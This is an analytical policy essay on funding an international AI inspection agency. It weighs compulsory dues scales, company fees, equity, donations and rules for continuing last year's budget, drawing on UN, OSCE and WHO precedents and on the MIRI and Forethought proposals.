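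Charging by share of the AI industry would satisfy a Burundian who objects to paying for inspections in California. But many countries that use AI heavily and benefit from making it safer would pay almost nothing, because their computing takes place abroad.

Measuring capacity would be difficult at first. The supercomputer figures leave out smaller clusters and secret ones, and computing has no equivalent of the national accounts standards. The treaty would have to specify how to compare different chips, whether to count idle ones, and whether to assign capacity to countries by location or by ownership. American companies run data centres in many countries, and a formula based on location would charge the host governments for them, much as Liberia pays tonnage dues on foreign-owned ships.

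Figures for each country's share of the AI industry would also go out of date quickly. By 2027 the oldest income figures in the UN's current scale will be ten years old, which is tolerable because most economies change slowly. But most of today's large AI data centres did not exist in 2022, so the agency would need to recalculate its shares every year. Many of the UN committee's experts oppose annual recalculation for the income-based scale because it would make bills less predictable and require the Assembly's approval each time.

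Inspections could solve part of the problem. *An International Agreement* would have governments locate existing AI chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and then track new ones from the factory. An agency that kept a register of these chips could use it to calculate dues at little extra cost.

Charging by the number of chips would probably give governments only a weak financial incentive to hide them, though hiding them would undermine the inspections. If members had 10 million advanced chips between them, the charge would be $50 per chip per year. Each chip would be worth about $31,000, based on the agreement's figure of $500,000 for 16. A government that hid 100,000 chips, worth about $3 billion, would therefore save $5 million a year. It would be far more likely to hide them for military or commercial reasons. Still, each inspection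 would also help determine a bill, so a government could present its objection to an inconvenient count as a dispute about money.

The concentration of computing power is a more serious problem. If the United States withheld its $375 million and everyone else paid in January, the agency would run out of money at the end of March. With $100 million in reserve, it would last until about mid-June.

A ceiling would fix this only by defeating the purpose of the formula. If no member could pay more than 22 per cent, the excess American share would pass to the other members, and China would reach the ceiling as well. The remaining members, which have a tenth of the computing power, would then owe 56 per cent of the budget.

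### What the largest payers would want in return

The United States is unlikely to accept a 75 per cent share of the agency's budget, because it has long resisted paying more than a certain share of the UN's, even when its share of world income was higher. The UN lowered its general ceiling to 25 per cent in the 1970s and to 22 per cent in 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) describes the dispute about arrears that preceded the second reduction. In the late 1990s the United States owed so much that it risked losing its vote in the General Assembly. Congress then passed the Helms-Biden agreement, which made payment conditional on reforms, and a lower American share was one of the results.

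If the United States did accept such a charge, it would probably want control over the agency. Under a rule of one vote per state, countries that together paid a tenth of the budget would have nearly all the votes. They could double the number of inspections and leave the United States to pay for most of them. American officials would have a reasonable case for a veto over the budget or for votes in proportion to payments, but either would weaken the independence that compulsory dues are supposed to protect.

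Curl suggests separating payments from votes, as CERN does by giving each member one vote however much it contributes. But CERN is a laboratory that its members want to use, and it has no power to close their companies' data centres. *An International Agreement* instead gives the United States and China control from the start, on the grounds that their participation is essential and that a small council can act quickly.

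A country could also stay out. If the United States stayed out and the budget remained at $500 million, computing-based dues would quadruple for everyone else, and China's bill would rise from $75 million to $300 million. China might then leave as well. A US absence would raise other countries' dues by 28 per cent on average under the UN scale, and by only 4 per cent under per-head dues.

One can object that the dues would hardly affect such a decision. Curl noted in 2024 that technology companies planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI data centres. A bill of $375 million is less than 0.4 per cent of even $100 billion, and the government could recover it from the companies. A country that rejected the agency would more likely do so because of the inspections. This is a good reply about cost, but it doesn't address control, because a government that pays three quarters of the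 budget has a strong bargaining position even if the amount is small to it.

A surcharge on an income-based scale would be more practical. The UN already uses one for peacekeeping, where the permanent members of the Security Council pay more because of their special responsibility for peace and security. In 2025 the American rate was 26.2 per cent and the Chinese rate 23.8 per cent, according to the UN. Both are about 19 per cent higher than their regular rates, and the surcharge pays for discounts to poorer members. An AI agency could apply the same surcharge to countries with large AI industries.

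The table compares the four bases on a $500 million budget. The last column shows how much other members' dues would rise on average if the agency had to replace the American share.

| Basis | United States | China | Share of the two largest payers | Increase if the US stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | $21M | $85M | 35% | 4% |
| UN regular scale | $110M | $100M | 42% | 28% |
| UN scale with peacekeeping surcharge | $131M | $119M | 50% | 35% |
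| Computing capacity | $375M | $75M | 90% | 300% |

The surcharge would make AI powers pay somewhat more for the work they create, but half the budget would then depend on two governments. If independence matters most, the regular UN scale is better, perhaps with a lower ceiling and some weight for population.

Members that still wanted a surcharge would have to decide who pays it. The countries with large AI industries will change, unlike the permanent members of the Security Council, which the UN Charter names. The treaty could therefore set a threshold, such as 5 per cent of members' combined computing power, which would require only a rough estimate for most countries. Countries close to the threshold would be the most likely to contest their figures.

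## The case for fees, investment and voluntary gifts instead of compulsory dues

Governments pay the dues under any scale, whether it is based on population, income or computing power, and any government can refuse. An AI agency could instead charge AI companies for inspections, sell shares in itself or rely on voluntary gifts. International bodies already use all three methods, but few of them have to overrule their funders.

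### Charging AI companies

Curl suggests an agency that enforces standards could charge for its audits. He counts 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, and supposes that each pays about $200,000 a year. He rounds the total to $10 million, but it is $9 million, which would pay for less than a week of the example agency's work.

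The fee could be much higher. Curl points out that listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. The agency would have to charge each company about five times that to cover its whole $500 million budget.

| Fee per company | Income from 45 companies | Share of a $500M budget |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 (Curl's estimate) | $9M | 1.8% |
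| $2.2M (average cost of Sarbanes-Oxley compliance) | $99M | 20% |
| $11.1M | $500M | 100% |

An $11.1 million fee would affect small developers much more than the largest ones, which would hardly notice it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, spends about $30 million a year on computing by Curl's figures, so the fee would equal more than a third of its computing bill. The agency could charge larger developers more, but it would depend on a few companies. If the five largest developers paid four fifths of the fees, each would provide $80 million a year on average.

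The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, gets more than 90 per cent of its income from fees, mostly paid by inventors and companies that file international patent applications. Applicants pay because they want a service that only WIPO offers. Member states also pay dues, but these are so small that no government could do WIPO much harm by withholding them.

AI developers would not normally ask for an inspection, but member states could create demand by banning the sale of any advanced model without the agency's certificate. The agency would then have more leverage over companies than over states, because it could withhold the certificate until a company paid. Companies also have no vote on the budget and can't withdraw from the treaty. If all 45 companies paid the same fee, each would provide at most 2.2 per cent of the agency's income, a tenth of the American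 share under the UN scale.

The agency would still depend on governments, because only national law can make companies pay. Curl's estimate assumes that member states require the audits. If 15 of the 45 companies were in one country, and that country repealed its law after an unwelcome ruling, the agency would lose a third of its fee income, or $167 million a year.

Companies can also threaten to leave. David Evan Harris and Anamitra Deb, in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, recount how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, threatened to pull its products from Europe if the EU's AI Act made developers disclose copyrighted training material. He later backed down, but a country with a much smaller market than Europe's might have given in first.

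Income from audit fees would also fall when the agency was strict. If it ordered a year's halt to large training runs, it would have few new models to certify but would need more inspectors to check for cheating. A fixed annual licence fee would provide steadier income than a charge per audit, although companies that had stopped training would soon object to paying it. Fees are therefore better suited to funding audits than the whole inspectorate, and Curl recommends them only as a supplement to other income.

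### Selling shares

Investors pay in advance for part ownership and can't take the money back when they dislike a decision. The International Monetary Fund works roughly like this. Its members subscribe capital, their votes depend largely on how much they subscribe, and the Fund covers its running costs mainly from what it earns on lending and investments. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, which is enough to block the most important decisions alone because they need 85 per cent.

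*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, applies a similar idea to AI. It proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites and privatised in 2001. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

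The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that had not trained very large models without permission or attacked members. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

Half of the 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and the other half in proportion to population. If every country outside the founding group were in good standing, India would get about 1 per cent of the equity. Population would therefore affect how this benefit is divided, but not what anyone pays.

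Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals would have no votes. The balance of power would therefore depend on who bought the shares on sale. The table assumes that countries in good standing can vote and that non-voting shares are excluded from the total.

| | Equity | Votes if countries buy all the shares on sale | Votes if companies buy them all |
|---|---|---|---|
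| United States | 52% | 52% | 67.5% |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 15% | 19.5% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Other buyers | 23% | 23% | none |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If companies bought all the shares for sale, the United States would have at least two thirds of the votes by itself, and only the need for the founders' agreement would restrain it. The draft treaty attached to Forethought's proposal omits that requirement.

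Forethought accepts an American majority because it doubts that the United States would otherwise join. It relies more on hardware than on money to limit American power. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted models.

Selling shares suits this project because it needs enormous sums and would have something to sell. On current trends, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which is 2,000 times the example agency's annual budget. No government would pay that as dues, but one might invest part of it in return for a share of the profits. The project could sell equity in stages to pay for successive training runs.

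A regulator has no such product. The only profits it could distribute would come from fees and fines, so its shareholders would gain whenever it charged more or certified more models. Giving members votes in proportion to their payments would damage its independence even more. A government with 52 per cent of the votes could decide whether inspectors visited its own laboratories, and it would not need to threaten to stop paying.

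Forethought's project would also do some regulating, because members would need its approval for any training run above 10²⁷ computing operations. It would judge its competitors' plans while selling its own models. Forethought wants the project to have a monopoly, at least for a time, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. But companies that remained in business would have good reason to distrust a regulator that profited from refusing them.

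A regulator could still fund itself from investments in other things. Curl mentions the US Federal Reserve, which pays its expenses with interest on the assets it owns. The Federal Reserve can create the money to buy those assets, whereas an AI agency would need somebody to give it an endowment. To cover a $500 million budget by spending 4 per cent of the endowment each year, it would need $12.5 billion. After that, no donor could withdraw its funding. But governments that hesitate over annual dues seem unlikely to give 25 years' worth at once. The agency would also have to avoid shares in AI companies, or it would lose money when its rulings hurt them.

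### Living on gifts

The best argument for gifts is speed. Governments may need years to negotiate a treaty and its scale of dues, while a foundation can make a grant in months. Harris and Deb want foundations to set up an interim institution straight away. It would bring experts together, help coordinate governments that are drafting incompatible rules, and try out methods of governing AI.

American private foundations gave an estimated total of more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, with about a third going to governance and policy. That third, roughly $100 million over six years, would fund the example agency for ten weeks. Foundations giving on this scale could start an advisory body, but they would have to give far more to keep an inspectorate going.

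Companies and governments have more money to give. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the Secretary-General proposed starting the Global Fund for AI with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help the countries with the least AI capacity acquire basic computing power, data and skills. The fund would not pay for regulation, but a regulator could use some of the proposed fundraising methods.

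Under one proposal, large technology platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $500 million a year would require between $1 trillion and $5 trillion of transactions. The UN compares this with a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year, for Unitaid, a global health agency. The precedent is weaker than it looks because governments such as France make passengers pay the charge. Platforms could end a voluntary contribution after an unwelcome ruling.

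Bonds would protect an agency better. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, has raised money with them since the 2000s. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells investors bonds backed by these pledges. Gavi receives the proceeds at once, and the donors' payments repay the bondholders. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in their first five years.

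If governments funded an AI agency this way, each donor would choose freely whether to pledge, but would then lose most of its power to punish the agency by withholding payment. The agency would already have the money, and a donor that stopped paying would be breaking a binding commitment on which investors relied. The drawback is that the agency would be spending future income early. When the money ran out, it would have to ask for new pledges from governments it had been inspecting.

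The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in Shanghai in July 2026, will combine gifts with dues. According to Magliveras, Article 9 of its agreement allows contributions from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council, WAICO's decision-making body, must approve them, and they may not distort the organisation's purposes. WAICO may also earn revenue from cooperative projects.

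The Council will base its scale of dues on the classes of the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail, and may also consider members' development and capacity to pay. The UPU has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. A country's class determines how many contribution units it pays for, and the UPU sets the value of a unit. The UPU has traditionally let countries choose their own class, so even these compulsory dues have a voluntary element.

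Klerk, a Russian business news site, reported in November 2026 that Russia's foreign ministry had published the agreement. The agreement leaves the details of the scale to financial regulations that the Council has yet to adopt, so it is too early to tell whether dues or gifts will pay for most of WAICO's work. It needs three ratifications to enter into force, and it is unclear whether it has done so. China ratified first, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, and the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government had accepted the agreement by decree. Klerk gives 26 November as the date of both the Russian decree and the agreement's entry into force, but names no third state.

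WAICO's rule on gifts sets no limit on how much one donor may give. If the Council can't reach consensus, two thirds of the members present and voting can approve a donation. If all 38 signatories ratified and only the minimum of 26 attended, 18 votes would be enough. While WAICO had only three members, two could approve a donation.

A Chinese AI company could therefore pay for much of WAICO's work if the Council agreed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, none of them a G7 or EU country. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, considers it an open question whether members will simply adopt Chinese-led standards. A dominant donor would do more damage in an agency that inspected the donor's laboratories than in WAICO, which is a platform for cooperation.

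### Keeping donors from running the agency

When the United States withdrew from the World Health Organization (WHO), the organization lost American gifts as well as dues. If an AI agency, like the WHO, relied on gifts for over three quarters of a $500 million budget, it would have at most $125 million of assured income, enough for three months. Curl considers gifts more acceptable for peripheral work, such as a one-off report.

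Donors can also influence an agency without threatening to leave. Even when an assembly has agreed on a full programme of work, donors can earmark their money for only the parts they like. Curl gives the example of governments that bypass an organisation's formal decision-making by forbidding it to spend their contributions on countries under their sanctions. A government could similarly offer an AI agency $50 million for inspections on condition that none took place on its own territory, which would make the agency look better funded but leave its most important work unfunded.

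Curl recommends three rules that the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas has proposed for voluntary contributions. Each project should have a minimum number of donors, no donor should provide more than a set percentage of a programme's budget, and the organisation should decide in advance which restrictions it will accept. For example, it might let a donor restrict money to vaccines, but not to coronavirus vaccines made in the donor's own country. An AI agency could accept money for inspecting data centres in general but refuse money for inspecting those of the donor's rival.

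The rule on restrictions costs the agency little, but the cap on one donor's share of a programme's funding can cost it a lot of money. Suppose one government offers $100 million for testing models and all other donors offer a total of $60 million. With a cap of 25 per cent, the agency could take only $20 million from the large donor, and the programme would have $80 million instead of $160 million. Staff would then be under pressure to raise the cap or to split the work into programmes that met it only on paper.

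Requiring a minimum number of donors also helps less if the donors act together. Ten allied governments, or ten companies that all oppose the same rule, could withdraw as easily as one. Fees have the same weakness, because 45 small payers in one industry share many interests.

Gifts in kind are harder to cap. The United Nations suggests that companies could supply services, including computing credits, at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and skilled workers. That may be a fair trade when the aim is to train civil servants. But if a regulator tested models on computers that a developer had donated, the developer might learn what the regulator was testing for, and could take the computers back if it disliked the results.

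## Should last year's budget continue when members cannot agree on a new one?

If members fail to pass a new budget, an agency can spend only a default amount. If its treaty doesn't set one, that amount may be zero, in which case the agency closes once the old budget runs out. An automatic continuing budget sets the default at last year's level. The European Union and the OSCE, a security organisation, have both used versions of this rule.

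The default matters most where a few states can block a budget. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey, lists a two-thirds vote for budgets at the IAEA and the WHO, and unanimity at ITER, the international fusion project. It also reports that security organisations are more likely than others to require unanimity. An agency that inspects AI laboratories would be much like a security organisation, so its founders might well give the largest members a veto over the budget.

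### The case for continuing the budget

Suppose that in October the agency orders a company to stop a training run, and members must pass next year's budget by the end of December. If the agency gets no money without a new budget, and the budget needs consensus, the company's government can close the agency by saying that it is still studying the proposal. It doesn't have to leave the treaty, defy the order or persuade any other state. By spring the inspectors will have found other jobs, and the company may have finished the run.

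A threat to block the budget can work even if nobody carries it out. Members that value the agency will make concessions to keep it open, and the member that values it least can hold out longest. That member might ask for fewer inspections or a friendlier director-general. Officials who face this threat every December will learn to avoid offending powerful members in the months before.

A continuing budget removes this threat, because a government then needs as much support to shrink the agency as others need to expand it.

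### The case for letting it expire

If a budget expires every year, officials have to explain how they spent the last one, and programmes that have lost support end without anyone having to act. If last year's budget continues automatically, someone has to assemble a majority to end each of those programmes, and the staff and countries that benefit will resist.

The United Nations has found it hard to drop old mandates. In 2005 world leaders called for a review of all mandates more than five years old. Developing countries and the major contributors fought over the review until the General Assembly ended it in 2008, according to *Article 17 (1)*, an official UN history of how the Assembly has used its budget powers. *United Nations System Funding* (Browne, 2006) describes a task force created by the US Congress that wanted every UN programme to have an expiry date.

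Expiry matters even more to the largest payers. Where each state has one vote, they are too few to pass a smaller budget, so refusing consent is their only power that reflects what they pay. Financial pressure can also produce useful reforms. In 1993 Congress held back a tenth of American dues to the UN's regular budget until the UN had an independent office to investigate waste and fraud. The General Assembly created one in July 1994.

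An AI agency could do more harm than a wasteful UN department. Its inspectors might leak trade secrets, or its rulings might favour one country's companies. A government that lets foreign officials halt work in its laboratories could reasonably want to reconsider the arrangement every year.

Supporters of continuation can answer that auditors and courts could discipline the agency without closing it. Those remedies are slower than a veto, and a large payer may not trust them. But a powerful member could veto the annual budget whether the agency had abused its powers or had properly used them against that member.

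### What the Kassebaum amendment obtained

In August 1985 the US Congress passed an amendment named after Senator Nancy Kassebaum. It barred the US from paying more than 20 per cent of the UN's budget unless large contributors received votes on budget matters in proportion to their dues. The American share was then 25 per cent. The amendment cut the US payment from $210 million to $168 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *State Dept. to Lobby Congress for U.N. Budget*. Other US spending cuts threatened to reduce the payment to almost $100 million, and the newspaper reported that the UN would probably be unable to pay its staff by the end of 1986.

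Weighted voting would have required amending the UN Charter, which was virtually impossible. Kassebaum later indicated she would accept a budget committee in which large donors had strong influence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials Cheer Adoption of Fiscal Reform by United Nations*. In December 1986 the Assembly agreed that its budget committee would decide by consensus. The American ambassador, Vernon Walters, called this "a two-way veto", because rich and poor countries could now block each other's budgets.

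Browne explains that a law of December 1987 then released the American contribution in stages. The UN could receive 40 per cent each October and another 40 per cent when the president certified progress on consensus budgeting, staff cuts and reducing the number of Soviet employees on fixed-term contracts. The last 20 per cent would follow 30 days after Congress received the certification, unless Congress objected. President Reagan certified progress in September 1988 and released $44 million, and a later certification released $144 million more. By then the United States owed the UN system over $500 million.

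The United States therefore got a veto instead of weighted votes, along with some progress on staffing. The UN had come close to bankruptcy in the process. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Meeting Our U.N. Obligations* welcomed the new budget discipline but said that the amendment had made the United States violate its treaty obligations. Many other members believed they had accepted consensus in return for full and punctual payment, and they were still asking for that payment more than ten years later.

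A continuing budget would not have stopped the amendment, because the UN had a valid budget throughout and the United States paid less than it owed. But it would have made the concession less valuable, because a veto over new budgets gives a state much less power if the old budget continues.

### What the six-month spending cap obtained

The large contributors used that veto in December 2005, when the Assembly had to adopt a budget for the next two years. The United States wanted management reforms and had proposed an interim budget of three or four months, according to DW's *UN Clinches Eleventh-Hour Budget Deal Linked to Reforms* (2005). Members compromised on a full budget of $3.79 billion, but the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, could spend only $950 million, enough for about six months, until the Assembly released the rest.

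The Group of 77 developing countries objected strongly to the cap but decided not to call for a vote. Their representative said that failing to adopt a budget would have caused a serious financial crisis. The lack of a usable default budget had helped the large contributors get their way.

In March 2006 Annan published 23 proposals. He wanted more freedom to manage the budget, and he suggested letting small groups of states work out budget decisions before the full membership considered them. The Group of 77 saw the small groups as an attack on the equality of states. It put its own resolution to a vote, and the Assembly passed it in May by 121 votes to 50, with the United States, Japan and the EU countries against. The resolution rejected the small groups and asked for more detail on most of the other proposals. Members had settled all budget questions by consensus for the previous twenty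 years, except for an annual resolution on peacekeeping in Lebanon.

The deadline then began to put pressure on the states that had imposed it. UN News' *Annan alerts General Assembly of July crisis if spending cap not lifted* reported UN officials' warning that a crisis would come in July unless the cap was lifted. On 30 June the Assembly released the money without conditions. The United States, Japan, Australia and Canada dissociated themselves from the decision, but none of them forced a vote or shut the UN down.

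A week later members agreed on a modest package that included new accounting standards, a larger cash fund and, as an experiment, limited freedom for the Secretary-General to move money. They postponed decisions on procurement and personnel. John Bolton, the American ambassador, had complained that only "bits and pieces" of reform were under discussion, according to Dawn's *US, Japan at odds with UN assembly* (2006). The cap may have kept reform on the agenda, but according to the UN's official history, lifting it helped members agree on the package.

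The amendment probably achieved more than the cap because Congress could withhold money for years without anyone else's consent. The cap would have required its supporters to shut down the UN on a particular date, which they weren't willing to do. But a government trying to escape an order to stop training an AI model might be willing to shut down the agency.

### How the default affects what members will accept

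A low default can produce a larger budget than a high one. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who wants to spend as much as possible and has the sole right to propose a budget. Voters can only accept the proposal or reject it and get the default. A voter who would like to spend $80 on schools will accept up to $160 if the default is zero, because $160 and zero are equally far from $80. If the default is $70, the same voter will accept at most $90.

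Letting last year's budget continue can protect the people who pay for it as well as those who spend it. Before 1987, when voters rejected an Oregon school district's proposed budget, the default was often zero or very little. From 1987 to 1990, the default was at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this change sharply limited the districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

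An international agency usually needs more than a simple majority of its members to agree on a budget. Suppose that five blocs want budgets of 40, 80, 110, 130 and 160, that each prefers whichever option is closer to its own figure, and that four must agree. If the budget falls to zero when they don't agree, a budget of 130 passes. The bloc that wants 40 opposes it, because zero is closer to its figure, but the other four prefer 130 to nothing.

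If last year's budget of 100 is the default, no change can pass, because only three blocs would vote for an increase to 110 and only two for a cut to 90. The table shows which budgets could replace other defaults.

| Default budget | Budgets that four blocs would accept instead |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything below 160 |
| 40 | Between 40 and 120 |
| 70 | Between 70 and 90 |
| 80 to 130 | None |
| 150 | Between 110 and 150 |

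With a default of zero, the size of the budget depends heavily on who proposes it. The most frugal bloc could get a budget of 40, since everyone prefers that to closure, while the most generous could get nearly 160. The UN's dispute followed this pattern. In December 2005 the large contributors offered a capped budget, and the developing countries accepted it to avoid having none. The following June, the contributors agreed to release the money because the alternative was a shutdown.

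So far every bloc wants the agency to exist. If the blocs that wanted 40 and 80 decide after a ruling that they want it closed, only three blocs will vote for any budget, one short of the four needed. The agency then shuts if the default is zero, but keeps its full budget if the default is 100. It would keep that budget even if a third bloc turned against it, because cuts also need four votes.

The budget freezes because last year's budget continues unless a supermajority agrees on a new one. If three blocs were enough to pass a new budget, they could raise a default of 100 to anything below 120. Founders who want the agency to grow could therefore lower the majority required. But three hostile blocs could then make deep cuts, so the agency would lose some of its protection.

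### What happens over many years

A budget frozen in cash slowly loses value. At 3 per cent inflation, a default of 100 is worth only 80 after about seven and a half years:

*100 ÷ 1.03^t = 80, so t = ln(1.25) ÷ ln(1.03) ≈ 7.5 years*

Once the default is worth less than 80, the second most frugal bloc provides the fourth vote for an increase. With annual budgets, this first happens in the eighth year, when the default is worth 78.9. But the bloc will accept no more than about 81, and inflation then erodes the new budget, so the agency ends up with roughly what that bloc wanted.

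The calculation assumes that the budget each bloc wants rises only with inflation. If growth in the AI industry made each bloc want a budget 5 per cent larger in real terms every year, an increase could pass in the third year. The agency would still be short of money for two years while its work grew.

A continuing rule also changes how members vote on temporary spending. Suppose the agency wants an extra $50 million for one year to investigate an accident. If that money becomes part of next year's default budget, frugal members may be unable to remove it, so they have good reason to vote against it. Members could avoid this problem by voting on one-off spending separately and leaving it out of the default.

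Mandatory spending, such as the US health programme Medicare, continues until somebody changes it, while discretionary spending lapses without a new vote. The difference affects bargaining when two parties repeatedly divide a fixed sum between a public good, which helps both, and payments to themselves. If spending on the public good is mandatory, the weaker party can insist on at least last year's level, whereas if it is discretionary, that party has little to fall back on when it rejects an offer.

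In this model, mandatory programmes lead to more spending on the public good. They also make both parties better off in expectation at the outset if the parties are patient, power changes hands often and both value the public good similarly. An AI agency may not meet these conditions. The United States and China are unlikely to lose their lead to other countries every few years, and they could disagree sharply about the agency's value after a contested ruling. Its members would also decide total spending, which the model treats as fixed.

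*Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studies two parties whose views of a public good's value may change over time. This fits AI better than assuming fixed views, because one accident or one new training method could change what governments want from inspectors. If last year's budget continues by default, a budget that both sides liked when they adopted it may later suit neither, or suit only the side that refuses to change it.

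### Four versions of the rule

A treaty can keep an agency open without freezing its budget in cash terms forever. The table shows what the $500 million example agency could spend, in today's money, if members never agreed on a new budget and inflation stayed at 3 per cent.

| Default budget | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen in cash | $485M | $431M | $372M |
| Indexed to inflation | $500M | $500M | $500M |
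| Cut by 5% a year in cash | $461M | $334M | $223M |
| Frozen in cash for one year, then zero | $485M | $0 | $0 |

Indexing protects an agency best against hostile members, because they gain nothing by waiting. But in the five-bloc example, it would keep the budget at 100 until the blocs changed their minds. It also protects only against rising prices. If the number of sites to inspect grew by 20 per cent a year, the same real budget would have to cover two and a half times as many sites after five years.

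A default budget that shrinks each year gives the agency's supporters a reason to compromise. If the default fell by 5 per cent a year in cash terms, the blocs could agree on an increase in the third year instead of the eighth. But a government that wanted to weaken the agency would only have to block new budgets. The agency's budget would then halve in real terms in less than nine years, compared with more than 23 under a cash freeze.

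A time limit on continuing last year's budget gives members a chance to negotiate but only postpones the danger of closure. If an AI agency's default expired after a set period, a government could wait for the deadline and then threaten closure again. Congress set such a limit in September 2006, when it passed a law called a continuing resolution that funded the State Department, which pays America's UN dues, until 17 November. The department received the figure passed by the House, the figure passed by the Senate or the previous year's funding, whichever was lowest. Congress had to vote for this extension, so it was not automatic.

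For an AI inspectorate, it would be hard to justify a default that eventually reaches zero.

Members who want to keep some control over spending could divide the budget instead. Of the $500 million, they might let the $350 million for inspections renew automatically, adjusted for inflation, and require an annual vote on the other $150 million, for research, conferences and training. Members could then punish waste by refusing to approve the second part, without interrupting inspections. They would have to stop officials from relabelling other costs as inspections.

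### The draft agreement between the United States and China

Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), either member of the US–Chinese council can block the budget, and the funding article provides no default budget if that happens. MIRI's *Summary*, which covers all fifteen articles, doesn't mention one either.

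The closest thing to a default is a general clause on council decisions, under which proposed changes fail if the members can't reach consensus. This could mean that the old budget stays in force, since a new budget would change it, or that the agency has no budget for the new year. The first reading wouldn't help in the first year, when there is no old budget to keep. The council also sets the scale of dues by consensus, so even if the agency kept its right to spend, the two countries might dispute whether they still owed dues.

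The draft is more precise about technical rules. In an emergency, the director-general can change the limits on training at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This expiry guards against abuse of an official's emergency powers. The draft leaves open whether the ordinary budget should also lapse.

This gap could undermine the rules on leaving. A withdrawing country must give 12 months' notice, during which the council and its technical body may take steps to ensure that it can't later build superintelligence. If the budget defaults to zero when members cannot agree, either country could block it and leave the technical body without money for this work. The ban on large training runs would remain in force, and both countries could still use their own intelligence services to check on each other, but other members would lose the shared inspectorate.

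A continuing budget may be easier to accept in an agency of two countries than in one with 150 members, because each country would give up the power to close the technical body with a veto but be assured that its rival couldn't close it either. The drawback would be a very long freeze. If one country wanted a budget of 60 and the other wanted 140, a default of 100 frozen in cash terms would take about 17 years to fall to 60 in real terms as inflation reduced its value, and only then would both countries accept an increase.

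The two governments could avoid much of this by writing the first budget and scale of dues into the treaty, letting both renew automatically, and linking the inspection budget to prices and to the number of declared computing sites. The inspection budget would then grow with the workload without a vote, though either country could still refuse to pay.

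## What happened to bodies that ran on last year's budget

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) is the closest match to an AI agency whose budget any large member could block. It observes elections, runs field missions and tries to prevent conflicts. Its 57 participating states, which include the United States and Russia, must all agree on its budget, and they failed to do so from January 2022 to March 2026. The European Union, Spain and the United States have also run on old budgets, but under different rules.

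| Body | What it may spend without a new budget | Does anyone have to vote? | Notable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE | A quarter of the last budget by 31 March, then a twelfth each month | No | January 2022 to March 2026 |
| European Union | Up to a twelfth of last year's budget each month, chapter by chapter | No | About six months in 1980 |
| Spain | Last year's budget | No | The 2023 budget, extended into 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
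| United States | Nothing for most agencies, unless Congress extends their funding | Yes | All of fiscal year 2025 |

### The OSCE's four years without a budget

The OSCE's *Financial Regulations* (1996) require members to approve each year's budget by 20 December. If they have not approved it by the start of the year, the secretary general may spend up to 25 per cent of the previous budget by the end of March, and up to one twelfth a month after that. The last approved budget, for 2021, was €138.2 million, so the OSCE could spend up to about €34.6 million in the first quarter of each year and €11.5 million in each later month. Members still owed dues, which the OSCE's *Financial Report and Financial Statements* (2024) put at €138.2 million for 2023, the second year without a budget.

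The OSCE had adopted earlier budgets weeks or months late. When members approved the 2006 budget in December 2005, the council's chairman believed it was the first they had ever adopted by the deadline (OSCE, 2005). They approved the 2018 budget in mid-February 2018 (Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *OSCE Unified Budget 2018 Approved*, 2018).

The OSCE's budget delay after 2021 lasted years because several governments were in disputes about more than money. The journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* that Russia blocked budgets mainly over the work of the OSCE's human rights office, which also observes elections. Armenia and Azerbaijan vetoed budgets over the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict.

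The rule kept the OSCE open through all of this. Without it, the organisation's authority to spend would have ended on 1 January 2022, eight weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In July 2025 the United States Mission to the OSCE (2025) credited good management with sustaining the organisation's activities, but said the lack of a budget was straining every institution and mission.

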